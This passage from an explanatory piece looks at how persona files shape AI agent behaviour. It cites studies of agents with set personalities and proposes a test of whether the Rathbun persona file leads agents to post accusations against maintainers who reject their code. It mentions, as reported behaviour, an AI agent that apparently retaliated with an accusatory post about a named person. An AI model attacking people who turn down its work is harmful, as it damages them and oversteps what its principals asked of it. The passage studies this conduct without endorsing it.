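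These differences are too large to dismiss easily, even with only one agent per persona. But they concern how the agents wrote, which the files described fairly directly. The researchers didn't test whether the contrarian would retaliate against someone who rejected its work. They also stopped the agents from editing their own files, citing the Rathbun case.

The same file can also lead to quite different behaviour from one run to the next. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left agents alone for thirty hours on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7 had a SOUL.md file that described them as curious and easily bored. Without being given a task, they built towers, spelled words with blocks and invented a form of bowling. They spent their time differently even though they shared the same file, model and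 starting point. Eight recorded reaching the taller of the island's two high points, while another mostly made pictures out of blocks and never climbed onto a platform. A single history like Rathbun's is therefore a poor guide to what a persona file usually leads an agent to do.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on Rathbun's file. Researchers could put copies of an agent into a closed imitation of GitHub, reject their code and count the accusatory posts. Some copies would get Rathbun's file, some the default file, and some Rathbun's file with the missing cautions restored. Half of each group would also get the reply "you respond, dont ask me", and researchers would repeat the test with several models. If an attack follows 2% of rejections, they would need about 150 runs of each version for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack, and more to compare versions reliably. The results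 would show how such a file tends to affect an agent's behavior, but not which model or version of the file produced the post about Shambaugh.
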